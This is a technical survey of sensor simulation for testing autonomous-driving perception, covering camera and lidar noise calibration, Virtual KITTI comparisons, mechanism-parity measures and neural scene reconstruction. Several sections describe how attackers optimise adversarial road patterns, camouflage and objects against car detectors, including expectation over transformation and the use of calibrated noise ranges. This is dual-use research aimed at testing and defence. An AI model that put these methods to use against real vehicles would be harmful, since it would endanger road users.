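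For an ordinary camera, the program adds up many frames within one exposure to create motion blur and caps the total at the full-well capacity. It then adds noise, applies gain, quantises the result and applies simplified colour processing. Smooth blur requires thousands of frames a second, so a neural network fills in most of them. In one test scene, Jungerman and colleagues cut the time to produce footage at 6,400 frames a second from about four hours to under four minutes.

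VisionSIM also covers thermal cameras, event cameras (which report changes in brightness instead of full images), two kinds of lidar, and inertial sensors whose offsets drift over time. CARLA's settings do not include this drift. VisionSIM's lidar model receives only distances and surface brightness from the renderer, so it cannot compute how fog or rain scatters the beam. Blender does not run in real time, and all the published tests are open-loop.

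### How the lidar replica's error fell by 1.53 m

Jungerman and colleagues calibrated their simulator against one commercial single-photon lidar, the ADS6311 from Adaps Photonics. The lidar sends out laser pulses, builds a histogram of the returning photons' arrival times, and calculates distance from the histogram's peak.

After detecting a photon, a detector cannot record another for about 11 nanoseconds. This dead time corresponds to 1.65 m of distance. The first photons of a strong reflection usually trigger the detector, and the later ones go unrecorded. This shifts the peak earlier, so the object seems closer than it is. Road signs are prone to this error because their surface sends light straight back to its source. Some of that light also bounces around inside the lens and housing, creating false points around the sign.

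The calibration had four parts:

1. The team recorded a plain black tarp with the real lidar. Starting from an ideally short laser pulse, an optimiser adjusted the simulated pulse over 1,000 rounds until the simulated histograms matched the recorded ones.
2. They included the dead time, so that the simulated detectors also missed late photons.
3. To measure glare, they turned off the laser and shone an infrared flashlight through a small opening onto single pixels. They recorded how the light spread from 49 positions and interpolated the rest.
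4. They placed a reflective stop sign in the laboratory, rebuilt the scene in Blender and compared the simulated distances with the real lidar's.

Modelling the pulse shape, the missed photons and the glare lowered the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, by about 1.53 m. The team fitted the pulse to the tarp alone, so the stop sign was a fair test of whether the model works on a new object. However, they set the sign's reflectivity by hand and approximated the lens. The error also depends on how much of the background the calculation includes, because the tarp was the hardest part to reproduce in Blender. These results come from one device, used indoors.

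Jungerman and colleagues converted a CARLA drive into single-photon lidar data. A pedestrian walking sideways blurred the histograms enough to cause distance errors of more than 3 m. CARLA's own lidar freezes the scene for each measurement, so it could not reproduce these errors.

The team also compared simulated and real data for thermal, event and single-photon cameras and for a second type of lidar. Simulated event counts were within 6% of a real camera's. The comparisons did not include an ordinary colour camera, the sensor that matters most for painted patterns and signs.

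### Fitting the noise of one real camera

A tester can estimate a camera's noise without knowing anything about its electronics. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) describes taking 100 pictures of a motionless scene with a fixed camera and fixed settings. For each pixel, the tester computes the mean and the variance over the 100 pictures, then plots one against the other. The points should lie near a straight line:

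variance = λ_read + λ_shot · mean

The slope λ_shot equals the gain *K*, and the intercept λ_read equals *K*²σ², where σ is the read noise in electrons. If the slope is 0.2 levels per electron and the intercept is 1, the read noise is √1 / 0.2, or 5 electrons. The tester repeats the measurement at each gain setting because the slope and intercept both change with gain.

The same fit helps with real recordings. To imitate a noisier camera than the one that made the recording, the tester can subtract the recording camera's two values from the noisier camera's and add only the missing noise.

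EMVA 1288 is an industry standard for such measurements. According to EMVA, the curve of variance against brightness yields the dark noise, the gain and the share of photons that release an electron. The linear version of the standard applies only to cameras whose output rises in proportion to the light. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras* explains that a growing number of cameras process images internally and no longer fit this model. The standard has a second version for these cameras, which treats the camera as a black box that takes in photons and puts out digital values. A tester who can only get compressed video from a car needs something like the second version, because noise suppression and the tone curve make the relationship between variance and brightness nonlinear.

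Repeated pictures also don't reveal errors that stay the same in every frame, such as a pixel that is always slightly too bright. *DiffPhysCam* combines these errors with read noise in one random term. This term has the right overall strength but, unlike a real fixed pattern, it averages out over successive frames.

Lens geometry needs its own calibration. CARLA's wide-angle camera accepts coefficients in the format used by OpenCV, a common image-processing library, so a tester can enter values measured from a real fisheye lens. Rong and colleagues provide ready-made models of specific devices in LGSVL, such as the Velodyne VLP-16 lidar. These models match the real devices' parameters and point cloud format, but Rong and colleagues don't describe any noise measurements used to build them.

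### How much noise a detector tolerates

Fitting the simulated noise carefully is worth the effort only if noise changes what the detector finds. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) tested automotive object detection with four lens openings at several gain levels. Up to a critical level, added noise affected precision only weakly. At the lowest gain, an f/1.8 opening did not perform significantly better than f/3.4 openings, although it admits about 3.6 times as much light. The statistical tests used few runs, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

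If detectors generally tolerate noise up to some threshold, a test at one moderate noise level can give the same score as clean images without measuring the safety margin. A tester would learn more by raising the noise in steps until the score drops, then comparing that level with the real camera's noise at night.

The method of adding noise affects the result. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) applies blur, exposure changes and random noise to driving images on a scale where 100% is the worst realistic case. At 100%, its underexposure effect makes the image four times darker. Darkening a finished image leaves the signal-to-noise ratio of a 100-electron pixel at about 9, but a real camera that received a quarter of the light would collect 25 electrons and have a ratio of 3.5. Because the paper treats noise as a separate effect,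 a realistic night image needs both darkening and added noise, in the right proportion.

Jungerman and colleagues give an example in which noise and blur decided whether detection worked. They simulated two sets of sensors in a dark scene with fast motion and ran the same detector on images reconstructed from each. Detection failed with a conventional camera paired with an event camera, but succeeded with 90% confidence with a single-photon camera paired with an inertial sensor. The detector had no extra training on either kind of image, so the comparison tests the sensors and software together and is weaker evidence about the sensors alone.

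Noise is probably only one reason DrivIng's camera-based detector scores lower at night, since headlights, glare and traffic also differ between day and night.

### Why an attacker varies the noise at random

A tester fits the simulated camera to one real camera because the result has to hold for that camera. An attacker who places a pattern beside a road usually cannot know which camera will pass or in what light, and even two cameras of the same model differ. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists manufacturing differences, such as a lens slightly out of line with the sensor, among the sources of error in car cameras, along with scratches, dirt and weather.

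Searching for a pattern on clean images creates a second problem. The search may find one whose effect depends on brightness differences of 3 electrons between small spots that average 100 electrons. Those differences appear in every frame of a clean rendering, but on a real sensor each pixel has about 11 electrons of noise, so most of the effect may vanish. The pattern would then be a false alarm that works only in the simulator.

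The usual remedy is to optimise the pattern for many cameras at once, which security researchers call expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker draws random values for exposure, blur, gain, noise and lens position, and computes how the resulting cameras would record the current pattern. The attacker then changes the pattern in the direction that increases the detector's average error over all the draws. Lens position should stay the same throughout one simulated approach, because a real car keeps the same camera, but photon and read noise should change in every frame.

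An attack pattern tuned to the average of many cameras will be no more effective on any one of them than a pattern successfully tuned to that camera alone. Tuning for too wide a range of conditions may weaken the pattern to accommodate images that no car camera produces, while too narrow a range may leave it ineffective when a lens is dirty. An attacker can choose a sensible range by measuring the noise of a few real cameras, so the tester's calibration method is useful to attackers as well.

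Users of CARLA 0.9.16 can redraw a reconstructed scene with a different camera configuration. They can also change the weather, lighting and architecture by giving a text prompt to Cosmos Transfer1, an image generator from NVIDIA. The generator is riskier for an attack search than changing the camera configuration, because it may alter the attack pattern along with the street.

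## Virtual KITTI: the same drives seen by a real and a simulated camera

The most direct way to check a simulated camera is to compare its image with a real photograph of the same moment. Researchers have done this since 2016, long before DrivIng, with a smaller pair of datasets, KITTI and its simulated copy, Virtual KITTI.

### Cloning five videos in Unity

KITTI is a public collection of recordings from a car driven around Karlsruhe, Germany, mostly in sunshine. The car carried cameras, a laser scanner and a navigation unit, and human annotators drew boxes around the cars in the scans. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016), Gaidon, Wang and colleagues rebuilt five of the videos in Unity: a crowded city street, a road leading to a busy intersection, the view from a stationary car at another intersection, a forest road with strong shadows, and a highway.

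The virtual camera follows the real camera's recorded path, and a script places the labelled cars frame by frame, much as DrivIng's kinematic replay later did. The team laid the main road along the camera's path and placed side streets, trees and buildings by hand, since KITTI has no position data for them. The cars therefore match their real positions, while the background only resembles Karlsruhe. The team positioned the sun by comparing shadows in real and rendered frames. Each world took about one person-day to build.

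Unity then renders each moment as a colour image, a map of distances, a map of object labels, and a map of how each pixel moves between frames. The team also rendered each drive with the camera turned and in different light and weather. NAVER LABS Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset* page lists 50 videos with 21,260 frames.

### Trackers on both versions

Gaidon and colleagues tested software that follows cars from frame to frame. They ran two trackers, DP-MCF and MDP, on detections from a network trained on real images. The main score, multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

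MOTA = 1 − (missed cars + false detections + identity switches) / labelled cars,

with each count summed over all frames. An identity switch occurs when the tracker confuses one car with another. Precision is the share of detections that are real cars, and recall is the share of cars that the detector finds.

| Tracker | Video | MOTA | Precision | Recall | Cars tracked at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
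| DP-MCF | real | 81.7% | 96.2% | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| DP-MCF | clone | 82.2% | 98.2% | 86.7% | 63.9% |
| MDP | real | 85.9% | 96.7% | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| MDP | clone | 86.0% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 60.3% |

The MOTA scores differ by half a point or less, and Gaidon and colleagues concluded that the gap between the real and virtual worlds was small. However, they chose the tracker settings for each pair of videos with an optimiser that rewarded high accuracy on both and penalised any difference between the two results, so part of the match comes from the tuning. The experiment supports the narrower claim that some settings let a tracker score high and about equally on both videos.

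The other columns differ more. On the clones, the detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more cars, which cancelled out in MOTA. On the highway video, DP-MCF's MOTA was 81.0% for the real recording and 82.0% for the clone, but the tracker followed 68.6% of the cars for most of their time in view in the real recording and only 44.8% in the clone. Gaidon and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to human annotators, who labelled half-hidden cars inconsistently, whereas Unity labels them by a fixed rule. If so, the comparison reflects differences in labelling as well as in the images.

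### Better rendering, mixed results

*Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) moved the five worlds to a newer version of Unity with better lighting and materials. It also added a second camera 53 cm to the right of the first, for software that estimates distance from two views. Every shape and trajectory stayed the same, so differences between the two versions come from the rendering.

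The new rendering made the clones much better training data. A detector and tracker trained on the five real videos reached a MOTA of 83.9% on seven other real videos. Training on the old clones gave 60.6%, and training on the new ones gave 71.5%, which closes nearly half the gap with real data.

The new version was not always a better stand-in for the real camera. Cabon and colleagues ran a network that estimates distance from a single image. On the second video, its average relative error was 10.8% on the real frames, 15.7% on the old clone and 22.6% on the new clone, so the more realistic pictures gave a result further from the real one. On the first video, all three errors were between 18.7% and 20.1%.

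The effect of simulated weather also depended on the rendering. Rain lowered DP-MCF's MOTA by 29.8 points in the old version and by 16.5 in the new one. KITTI has no recording of the same drive in the rain, so nobody can tell from these data which figure is closer to the real effect.

### How alike the images look

Paired frames let researchers check whether the two images look alike, whether a model scores similarly on both, and whether it uses the same parts of both images. A good result on one check does not guarantee a good result on another.

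The oldest measures of image similarity compare pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) for 8-bit images, where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and patterns, and LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's responses to the two images. FID, KID and CMMD compare collections of images, so the images don't have to be paired, but they can't show that one frame is missing a car.

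Pixel measures such as MSE and PSNR weight every pixel equally. Suppose a rendered KITTI frame of 1,242 × 375 pixels omits a pedestrian who covers 20 × 50 pixels, leaving each of those pixels wrong by 50 brightness levels. The omission adds about 5 to the MSE, whereas making the whole frame 10 levels too bright adds 100. The harmless change in brightness therefore raises the MSE, from which PSNR is calculated, about 19 times as much as the missing pedestrian does.

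In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024), Lambertenghi and Stocco tested 13 measures of image likeness. They used two image-translation networks, CycleGAN and pix2pix, to make Virtual KITTI frames look like photographs, then ran the car detector YOLOv3 on the results. If a measure is useful, detection errors should be smaller on images that score as closer to the real ones. On the pix2pix images, those that PSNR scored as more similar instead had larger errors, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. On the CycleGAN images, PSNR and SSIM had almost no relationship with detection error.

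Lambertenghi and Stocco got better results from a measure limited to the relevant objects. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel, and compared only the vehicle pixels before and after translation. This measure correlated with detection error in the right direction for all six translators, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.57. Correlations near the low end of that range are too weak to predict much about a single image.

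Improving realism can still help a model. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) applied an image generator and then a translation network to Virtual KITTI 2, which brought the clones close to KITTI as measured by CMMD. The segmentation network Mask2Former scored higher on the enhanced images than on the originals, but a higher score on synthetic images does not establish agreement with the real frames.

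### Equal scores on different frames

The following numbers are invented. A detector looks for one pedestrian in each of ten frames, in the real image and in its clone.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | found | found | missed | missed | found | found | found | found | found | found |
| Clone | found | found | found | found | found | found | missed | missed | found | found |

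The detector finds 80% of the pedestrians in both the real and simulated versions, so a comparison of averages shows no reality gap. But the two sets of results agree in only six frames out of ten. If the detector missed a random 20% of pedestrians in each version independently, they would agree in 68% of frames on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

This clone is useless for finding failures. Both simulated failures are false alarms, and two of the eight simulated passes fail in reality, so the rate of false confidence is 25%. An engineer relying on the clone would repair the detector for frames 7 and 8 and miss the real failures in frames 3 and 4.

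A frame-by-frame comparison reveals the problem if the report lists which frames failed as well as how many. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) set a similar requirement in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*. Safety-critical errors on a synthetic image should indicate errors on the real one, and the absence of such errors should indicate safety. Adjusting their image generator toward this goal strengthened the correlation between errors on synthetic and real images.

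### Finding the parts of an image that decide the output

In six of the ten frames, the detector gives the same answer for both images, but it may do so for different reasons. For example, it may rely on the pedestrian's outline in the photograph and on a shadow on the ground in the clone. If a tester then moves the sun or an attacker places a pattern on the road, the change may affect evidence that the detector uses in only one of the two images.

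A group led from the University of Warwick calls agreement on the decisive evidence mechanism parity. Its main study, from November 2026, is *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, by Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026). The team tested three frozen systems, meaning networks whose weights stay fixed throughout: a small steering network, and two parts of a network called YOLOP, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. The method has six steps:

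1. The program runs a system on a real frame and reduces the output to one number *s*. For the steering network this is the steering value, and for the others it is the average probability that a pixel belongs to the drivable area or to a lane line.
2. It searches for a small, smooth change to the image that moves *s* by 0.1. Starting from the original image *x*, an optimiser adjusts the pixels of a copy *x′* to minimise (*s*(*x′*) − target)² + *w* · mean|*x′* − *x*| + *λ* · TV(*x′*). The second term keeps the change small. TV, the total variation, is high for speckled images, so the third term keeps the result smooth.
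3. It records how much each pixel changed. The pixels with the largest changes form the decisive part of the image.
4. It averages this map over a grid of 16 × 16 cells.
5. It repeats the procedure for the synthetic frame and computes the mean squared difference between the two grids. The result is called decisive-feature fidelity (DFF), although a lower value means a closer match.
6. Mask2Former labels the image by class, such as road, sky or building. The program averages the map within each class and compares the averages, which shows which parts of the scene gained or lost influence.

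The synthetic images in this study came from ten versions of an image generator trained to imitate Virtual KITTI 2, not from Unity itself. Each version produced counterparts of 96 real frames from three of the videos, which gives 2,880 comparisons across three systems. Two earlier papers by the same group (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues) are better evidence about a game engine because they used 2,126 pairs of real frames and Unity clones. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) introduced DFF, and *C-DFF* (2026) added the classes.

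### Matching outputs, shifting evidence

If matching outputs implied matching evidence, pairs with closer outputs would have lower DFF values, and the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF would be close to −1. The correlations are all close to zero:

| System | Generated images, 96 pairs | Generated images, 60 pairs from two other videos | Unity clones (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
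| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | +0.13 |

For these systems, agreement between outputs is almost no help in predicting whether the evidence agrees. In the main set of 2,880 comparisons, Safaei and colleagues found 426 (14.8%) in which the generated image ranked high on appearance and output but poorly on evidence. That is close to the 13.5% expected by chance if the rankings were unrelated.

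The outputs themselves often differed. With the standard generator, the drivable areas for the real and generated images overlapped by only 38% on average. Correct outputs reached for the wrong reasons are a problem in addition to these differences.

A correlation near zero could also mean that DFF measures mostly noise. To test this, the team trained two copies of the steering network, one to read the steering value from the brightness of a small patch in the top left corner and the other to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 frames, the team set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. The first copy's decisive maps concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level. Its DFF from the original was 0.00049, compared with 0.00023 for the copy that used the road.

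At least for steering, DFF can thus detect a change in the evidence a network uses even when the output doesn't show it. A similar control did not work for the two YOLOP systems. The steering control also gives a rough scale for judging DFF values. With the standard generator, the steering network's average DFF between real and synthetic images was 0.00024, about the same as between the original network and the road-using copy. The match is only suggestive because the control compared different networks on the same images, but it gives no sign that the network typically switches to entirely different evidence.

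The measured evidence also depends on the method used to locate it. The team tried a second method, based on how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and it ranked the drivable-area pairs similarly to DFF (a correlation of 0.87). For steering and lane lines, the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.11. Output agreement was a poor guide under both methods, but a tester could not rely on DFF to pick out suspect steering or lane-line frames.

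Safaei and colleagues found that terrain, walls and sky influenced steering more in the Unity clones than in the real images, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings influenced it less. These shifts are averages over cells of about 78 × 24 pixels on a 1,248 × 376 frame, and each cell is larger than a distant sign. The team set the pass marks so that 90% or 95% of the pairs in a calibration set pass. A pass therefore means that a pair is no worse than most others, and its evidence may still not match.

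In 2025, Safaei and colleagues reduced the mismatch for all three systems by using DFF as feedback to adjust an image generator's settings. In November 2026 they retrained the generators themselves with the same kind of feedback and found no significant improvement. They advise using the measure only as evidence against simulated results, since a match cannot show that a system is safe.

### What paired frames cannot show

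All these comparisons are open-loop tests: the virtual camera repeats the real car's path, whatever the steering network decides.

A network that steers slightly too far left on every rendered frame can therefore get the same score as one whose errors are the same size but alternate between left and right. On a road, the first car would drift out of its lane unless the network corrected itself, while the second would wobble but stay roughly on course. Showing this difference requires a closed-loop comparison, such as the one between a small real Donkey Car and its simulated copy.

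The recordings also lack the images that such a drift would produce, because KITTI's driver kept to the lane. Virtual KITTI can render the view from a car with two wheels over the line, and it already includes versions with the camera turned by 15 or 30 degrees. But these images have no real counterparts, so nobody can check whether a model responds to them as it would on the road.

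## Cam2Sim: copies reconstructed from camera recordings

For DrivIng and Virtual KITTI, people had to model or place buildings, signs and trees, and the results still differed visibly from photographs. Neural reconstruction avoids most of that work. A program learns a 3D scene from recorded photographs, then draws it from new camera positions. The colours and textures come from real images, so the pictures look much more like real camera images. But the scene is harder to change than one in a game engine, and it is often inaccurate away from the recorded path.

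### Neural radiance fields

The program needs photographs with known camera positions and directions. If the positions and directions are missing, software such as COLMAP estimates them by matching points that appear in several photographs.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a learned function. For any point in space, it gives a density, meaning how strongly the point blocks light, and a colour that may depend on the viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and samples the function at regular steps:

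pixel colour = Σ *T*ᵢ · (1 − e^(−*σ*ᵢ · *δ*)) · *c*ᵢ

- *σ*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are the density and colour of sample *i*.
- *δ* is the distance between samples.
- *T*ᵢ is the share of light that passes all the samples in front of sample *i*.

Air has a density near zero, so it adds almost nothing to a pixel's colour. If a ray meets a traffic sign with a density of 6 per metre and the samples are half a metre apart, the sample at the sign supplies 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, of the colour, leaving 5% for whatever is behind it.

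Training uses the same calculation. The program computes pixels of the recorded photographs, compares them with the real pixels, and adjusts the function slightly to reduce the difference. The sign's shape emerges without anyone supplying it, because a dense patch in the right place matches photographs from many directions.

Rendering an image is slow because every pixel needs many samples. Instant-NGP is a faster version that stores learned values in 3D grids but uses more memory.

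### Gaussian splatting

Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids called splats. Each splat has a centre *μ*, an opacity, a colour that can change with the viewing direction, and a covariance matrix *Σ* that sets its size and orientation. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, give a splat's strength at a point *x* as

*g*(*x*) = exp(−½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

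which is 1 at the centre and fades smoothly outwards.

The program draws an image by projecting the splats onto it as flat ellipses and blending them from front to back. If the front splat covers a pixel with an opacity of 0.6 and the next one with 0.5, they supply 60% and 20% of the colour, and the remaining 20% comes from behind them. Training starts from a rough point cloud and adjusts the splats until the drawn images match the photographs. Because the program skips empty space, it can draw in real time, which helps in a closed-loop test.

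### Why quality falls away from the recorded path

Both methods fit photographs, but a good fit doesn't guarantee correct geometry. A car drives forward along one line, so objects far ahead barely shift between frames and their distance remains uncertain. Suppose the program places a 60 cm sign 33 m away instead of 30 m and makes it 10% larger. From the recorded position, the sign looks the same as it would at the correct distance and size. From 3 m to the side, a camera with a 60° horizontal field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide would show the sign about 15 pixels from its correct position, nearly half the sign's width of about 33 pixels.

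Other surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van, may not appear in the recording. *FreeSim* (2024) attributes the poor off-path images to this lack of training photographs. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds closed-loop simulations from dashcam videos, describes a similar limit for small roadwork objects, which the camera records only briefly and from a narrow range of directions.

Measuring the loss requires real photographs from off the path. Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, took them from three public datasets in which cars had driven through the same places on different routes or carried cameras facing several ways. The benchmark has 90,810 frames. Here are the results for one method of each kind, in PSNR, where higher is better:

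| Change of view | Splatting, near training views | Splatting, off path | NeRF (Zip-NeRF), near training views | NeRF (Zip-NeRF), off path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another lane | 21.4 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 14.1 |
| Side cameras instead of front and rear | 25.8 | 19.5 | 29.1 | 17.4 |
| Another route through a junction | 21.2 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 14.4 |

A drop of 5 points means the mean squared error is about three times as large. Part of the drop may come from differences in light and traffic between drives. Quality near the training views is also a poor predictor of quality elsewhere. In the side-camera test, Zip-NeRF scored best of nine methods near the training views and second worst off the path.

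*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks geometry directly by projecting traffic signs from an HD map into views shifted sideways by 1 to 3 m and testing whether a detector finds them there. In views rendered by ReconDrive, a splatting method, signs appeared further from their true positions as the shift grew, and the detector missed signs that were clearly visible in the real photograph.

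Some newer methods use an image generator to fill in missing views. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) tests this approach at sideways shifts of 3 and 6 m. Its most useful test compares the output with real photographs taken from across the lane, because a generator can produce a convincing street that does not match the real one.

### How Cam2Sim builds a street

*Cam2Sim* uses splatting for the images and CARLA for everything else. It needs only front-camera images and the camera's positions, and works as follows:

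1. It downloads the road layout from OpenStreetMap and converts it into a map that CARLA can load.
2. The detector FCOS3D looks for parked cars in each image. The program converts its detections to map positions, groups those that belong to the same car, and averages them, giving confident detections more weight. It can use lidar data instead, and a person can correct the result.
3. The program removes the recording car's bonnet and the sky from the images, splits the route into overlapping sections, and trains splats for each section.
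4. It aligns the splats with the CARLA map by matching camera positions.
5. CARLA moves the car, and the splats supply the camera image from its current position.

The car can replay the recorded drive, or driving software can steer it in a closed loop. The scene is static, with parked cars but no traffic.

### Real, rendered and reconstructed drives in Munich

The team tested Cam2Sim on one 450 m residential street in Munich with three bends, no lane markings, and parked cars that narrow the road. A modified Volkswagen Passat drove the street at 20 km/h. An end-to-end model called DAVE-2 steered from the front camera's images, and a separate controller held the speed.

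Cam2Sim replayed 3,144 frames to compare the simulated images with the real ones. PSNR rose from 11.2 with CARLA's own rendering to 16.7 with splats, which cut the typical error from 70 to about 37 brightness levels out of 255. FID, which is lower for a closer match, fell from 246 to 38. The layout of the CARLA scene matched the real one well for the road, with an overlap of 85%, but less well for cars, with 58%.

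The team then ran the driving model three times in each setting.

| | Real street | Splat images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | not reported |
| Average steering jitter (radians per second) | 1.17 | 0.87 | not reported |

With CARLA's images, the simulated car left the road twice and hit another car once. These were false alarms, since the real car completed the street every time, and they did not occur with the splat images.

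However, the virtual car didn't drive like the real one. It was outside the corridor for two thirds of the route, by 49 cm on average, and its path was up to about 2.2 m from the real car's. On a street narrowed by parked cars, a car that is half a metre off its path could scrape a mirror. The virtual car's steering was also about a quarter smoother, so a test of comfort or steering wear would give too favourable a result.

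The image scores come from the recorded path, where splats look best, but the virtual car spent much of its time beside that path. The experiment also cannot measure how often the simulator passes a car that would fail in reality, because the real car never failed. A simulator in which every car passes would have had the same completion rate. Even for this street, three passes out of three are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence.

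### Turning simulator images into photographs

A developer can also keep the simulator and make its images more realistic instead of reconstructing the street. Lim and colleagues did this for their Korean replica with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Three add-on networks guide the model using the simulator's rendered view, a map of distances and a map of object classes. The team trained these networks on real frames paired with rendered copies of the same moments, from 134 clips with about 24,000 frames.

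The simulator still supplies the labels, so every new simulated drive gives labelled training images at little cost. The team used the pipeline for the recorded drives and for 241 simulated clips that had no real counterpart, then trained detectors on the generated images. The scores are mAP on real images from the two districts:

| Training images | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the two districts | 48.8 | 55.2 |
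| Real, from other districts | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Generated only | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Generated, plus real from other districts | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Trained only on the generated images, DETR3D reached 93% of its score with local real images, and PETR reached 89%. For PETR, the generated images were slightly worse than real images from elsewhere. The last row scores higher than the first, but its training set has about four times as many frames.

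A separate experiment with FCOS3D kept the number of frames fixed and replaced real frames with generated versions of the same scenes. The score fell from 37.6 to 36.1 with half the frames replaced, and to 33.9 with all replaced. Training on the plain simulator images had given only 6.9, so most of the improvement came from the generator.

The detectors trained without local photographs, but the generator had trained on them, and the team had rebuilt the scenes using human labels of those recordings. The results therefore do not show that a developer can skip data collection in a new district. A stronger test would apply the trained generator to a third district whose photographs it had not trained on.

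*NeuralSRender* (2026) tried a similar approach on CARLA videos. A detector trained on the converted videos scored 40.6 on real images, compared with 35.1 for one trained on the original renderings. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the real one by at least half. When the distance map was the generator's only guidance, the score fell to 30.9, so converting videos with too little guidance can make the training data worse.

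Image errors that are acceptable in training data can make a test invalid. When Lim and colleagues tried another way of feeding the rendered view to the generator, the resulting images lost thin structures such as lane markings. A detector can still learn to detect cars from such images, but a lane-keeping test on them would be meaningless.

### Attacks searched for in a reconstruction

An attacker searching for an adversarial object needs to know how a small change in its colour affects the car's path. CARLA does not provide this directly because its renderer is not differentiable. A NeRF renders images using differentiable operations, so an attacker can calculate the effect backwards from the path to the colour.

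Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, used scenes reconstructed from camera images to look for objects that push a car off its path. They first treated the CARLA simulator as the "real" world, reconstructed one of its intersections from 1,800 images, and searched inside the reconstruction for colours for two small cars and three fire hydrants. Then they put the recoloured objects back into CARLA. For a physical test, they reconstructed a room from 2,161 phone photographs and used a network they had trained to steer a small remote-controlled car round a taped track.

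The table gives the total deviation from the intended path, averaged over five searches. The units differ between the two settings, so only values in the same row can be compared.

| Test | No attack | Attack, in the reconstruction | Same attack, in the target scene | Random colours, in the target scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
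| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |
| Small car, pattern inserted into its video | 48 | 157 | 248 | 46 |
| Small car, pattern on a monitor | 48 | 157 | 76 | 47 |

Between 28% and 45% of the extra deviation remained when the attack was moved from the reconstruction to CARLA. On the small car, the attack was strong when a computer inserted the pattern into the live video but much weaker when a real monitor beside the track displayed it, although the car still left the track occasionally. The increase of 28 was smaller than the standard deviation of 48 between searches. The authors suspect that the monitor changed the pattern's appearance. So the last row, the only one with a physical object, is weak evidence that the attack works, even on a toy-sized car.

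Retraining the network on the discovered attacks brought its CARLA errors back to about their normal level. The team then trained a more robust network on these attacks and on more examples with the objects in random positions. A search that could both move and recolour the objects still found attacks against this network, and its right-turn error in CARLA rose from 1,648 to 2,707.

Later studies moved from NeRFs to splats. Lou and colleagues searched for a camouflage that hides a car from detectors, and found a flaw in their own earlier splat-based method. Standard splats can have a different colour from each direction, so the search could settle on a pattern that paint can't reproduce because it looks different from the left and the right. *R-PGA* separates the surface's own colour from the light falling on it. The team put the resulting camouflage on a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200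 photographs in three kinds of light. It lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 from 0.91 to 0.28, while the best earlier camouflage lowered it to 0.33.

The team took these photographs from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m at full scale, and at pitch angles of 30° and 60°, much steeper than one car's view of another. The experiment measured detection in single images, so it doesn't show whether a moving car would fail to brake.

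Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, extended the idea to cars that combine cameras with lidar. They inserted a splat-based traffic cone into recorded nuScenes drives at 919 positions in 436 scenes. Because many detectors combine data from several moments, the cone also has to appear correctly in earlier camera frames and lidar sweeps. The attack lowered three detectors' confidence that a cone was there. The test was open-loop and the attack was white-box, with a separate cone optimised for each detector.

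### How well a reconstruction predicts a printed patch

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, used reconstructions to check attacks rather than to search for them. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They then rendered the same views from splat reconstructions with the patch added digitally. The patch fooled an image classifier in 45.3% of the photographs and 46.0% of the reconstructed views.

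The team calls this 99.3% agreement, but the figure only compares two averages. The breakdown by distance is more informative:

| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Reconstructed views | Flat patch pasted into the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 m or more, 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

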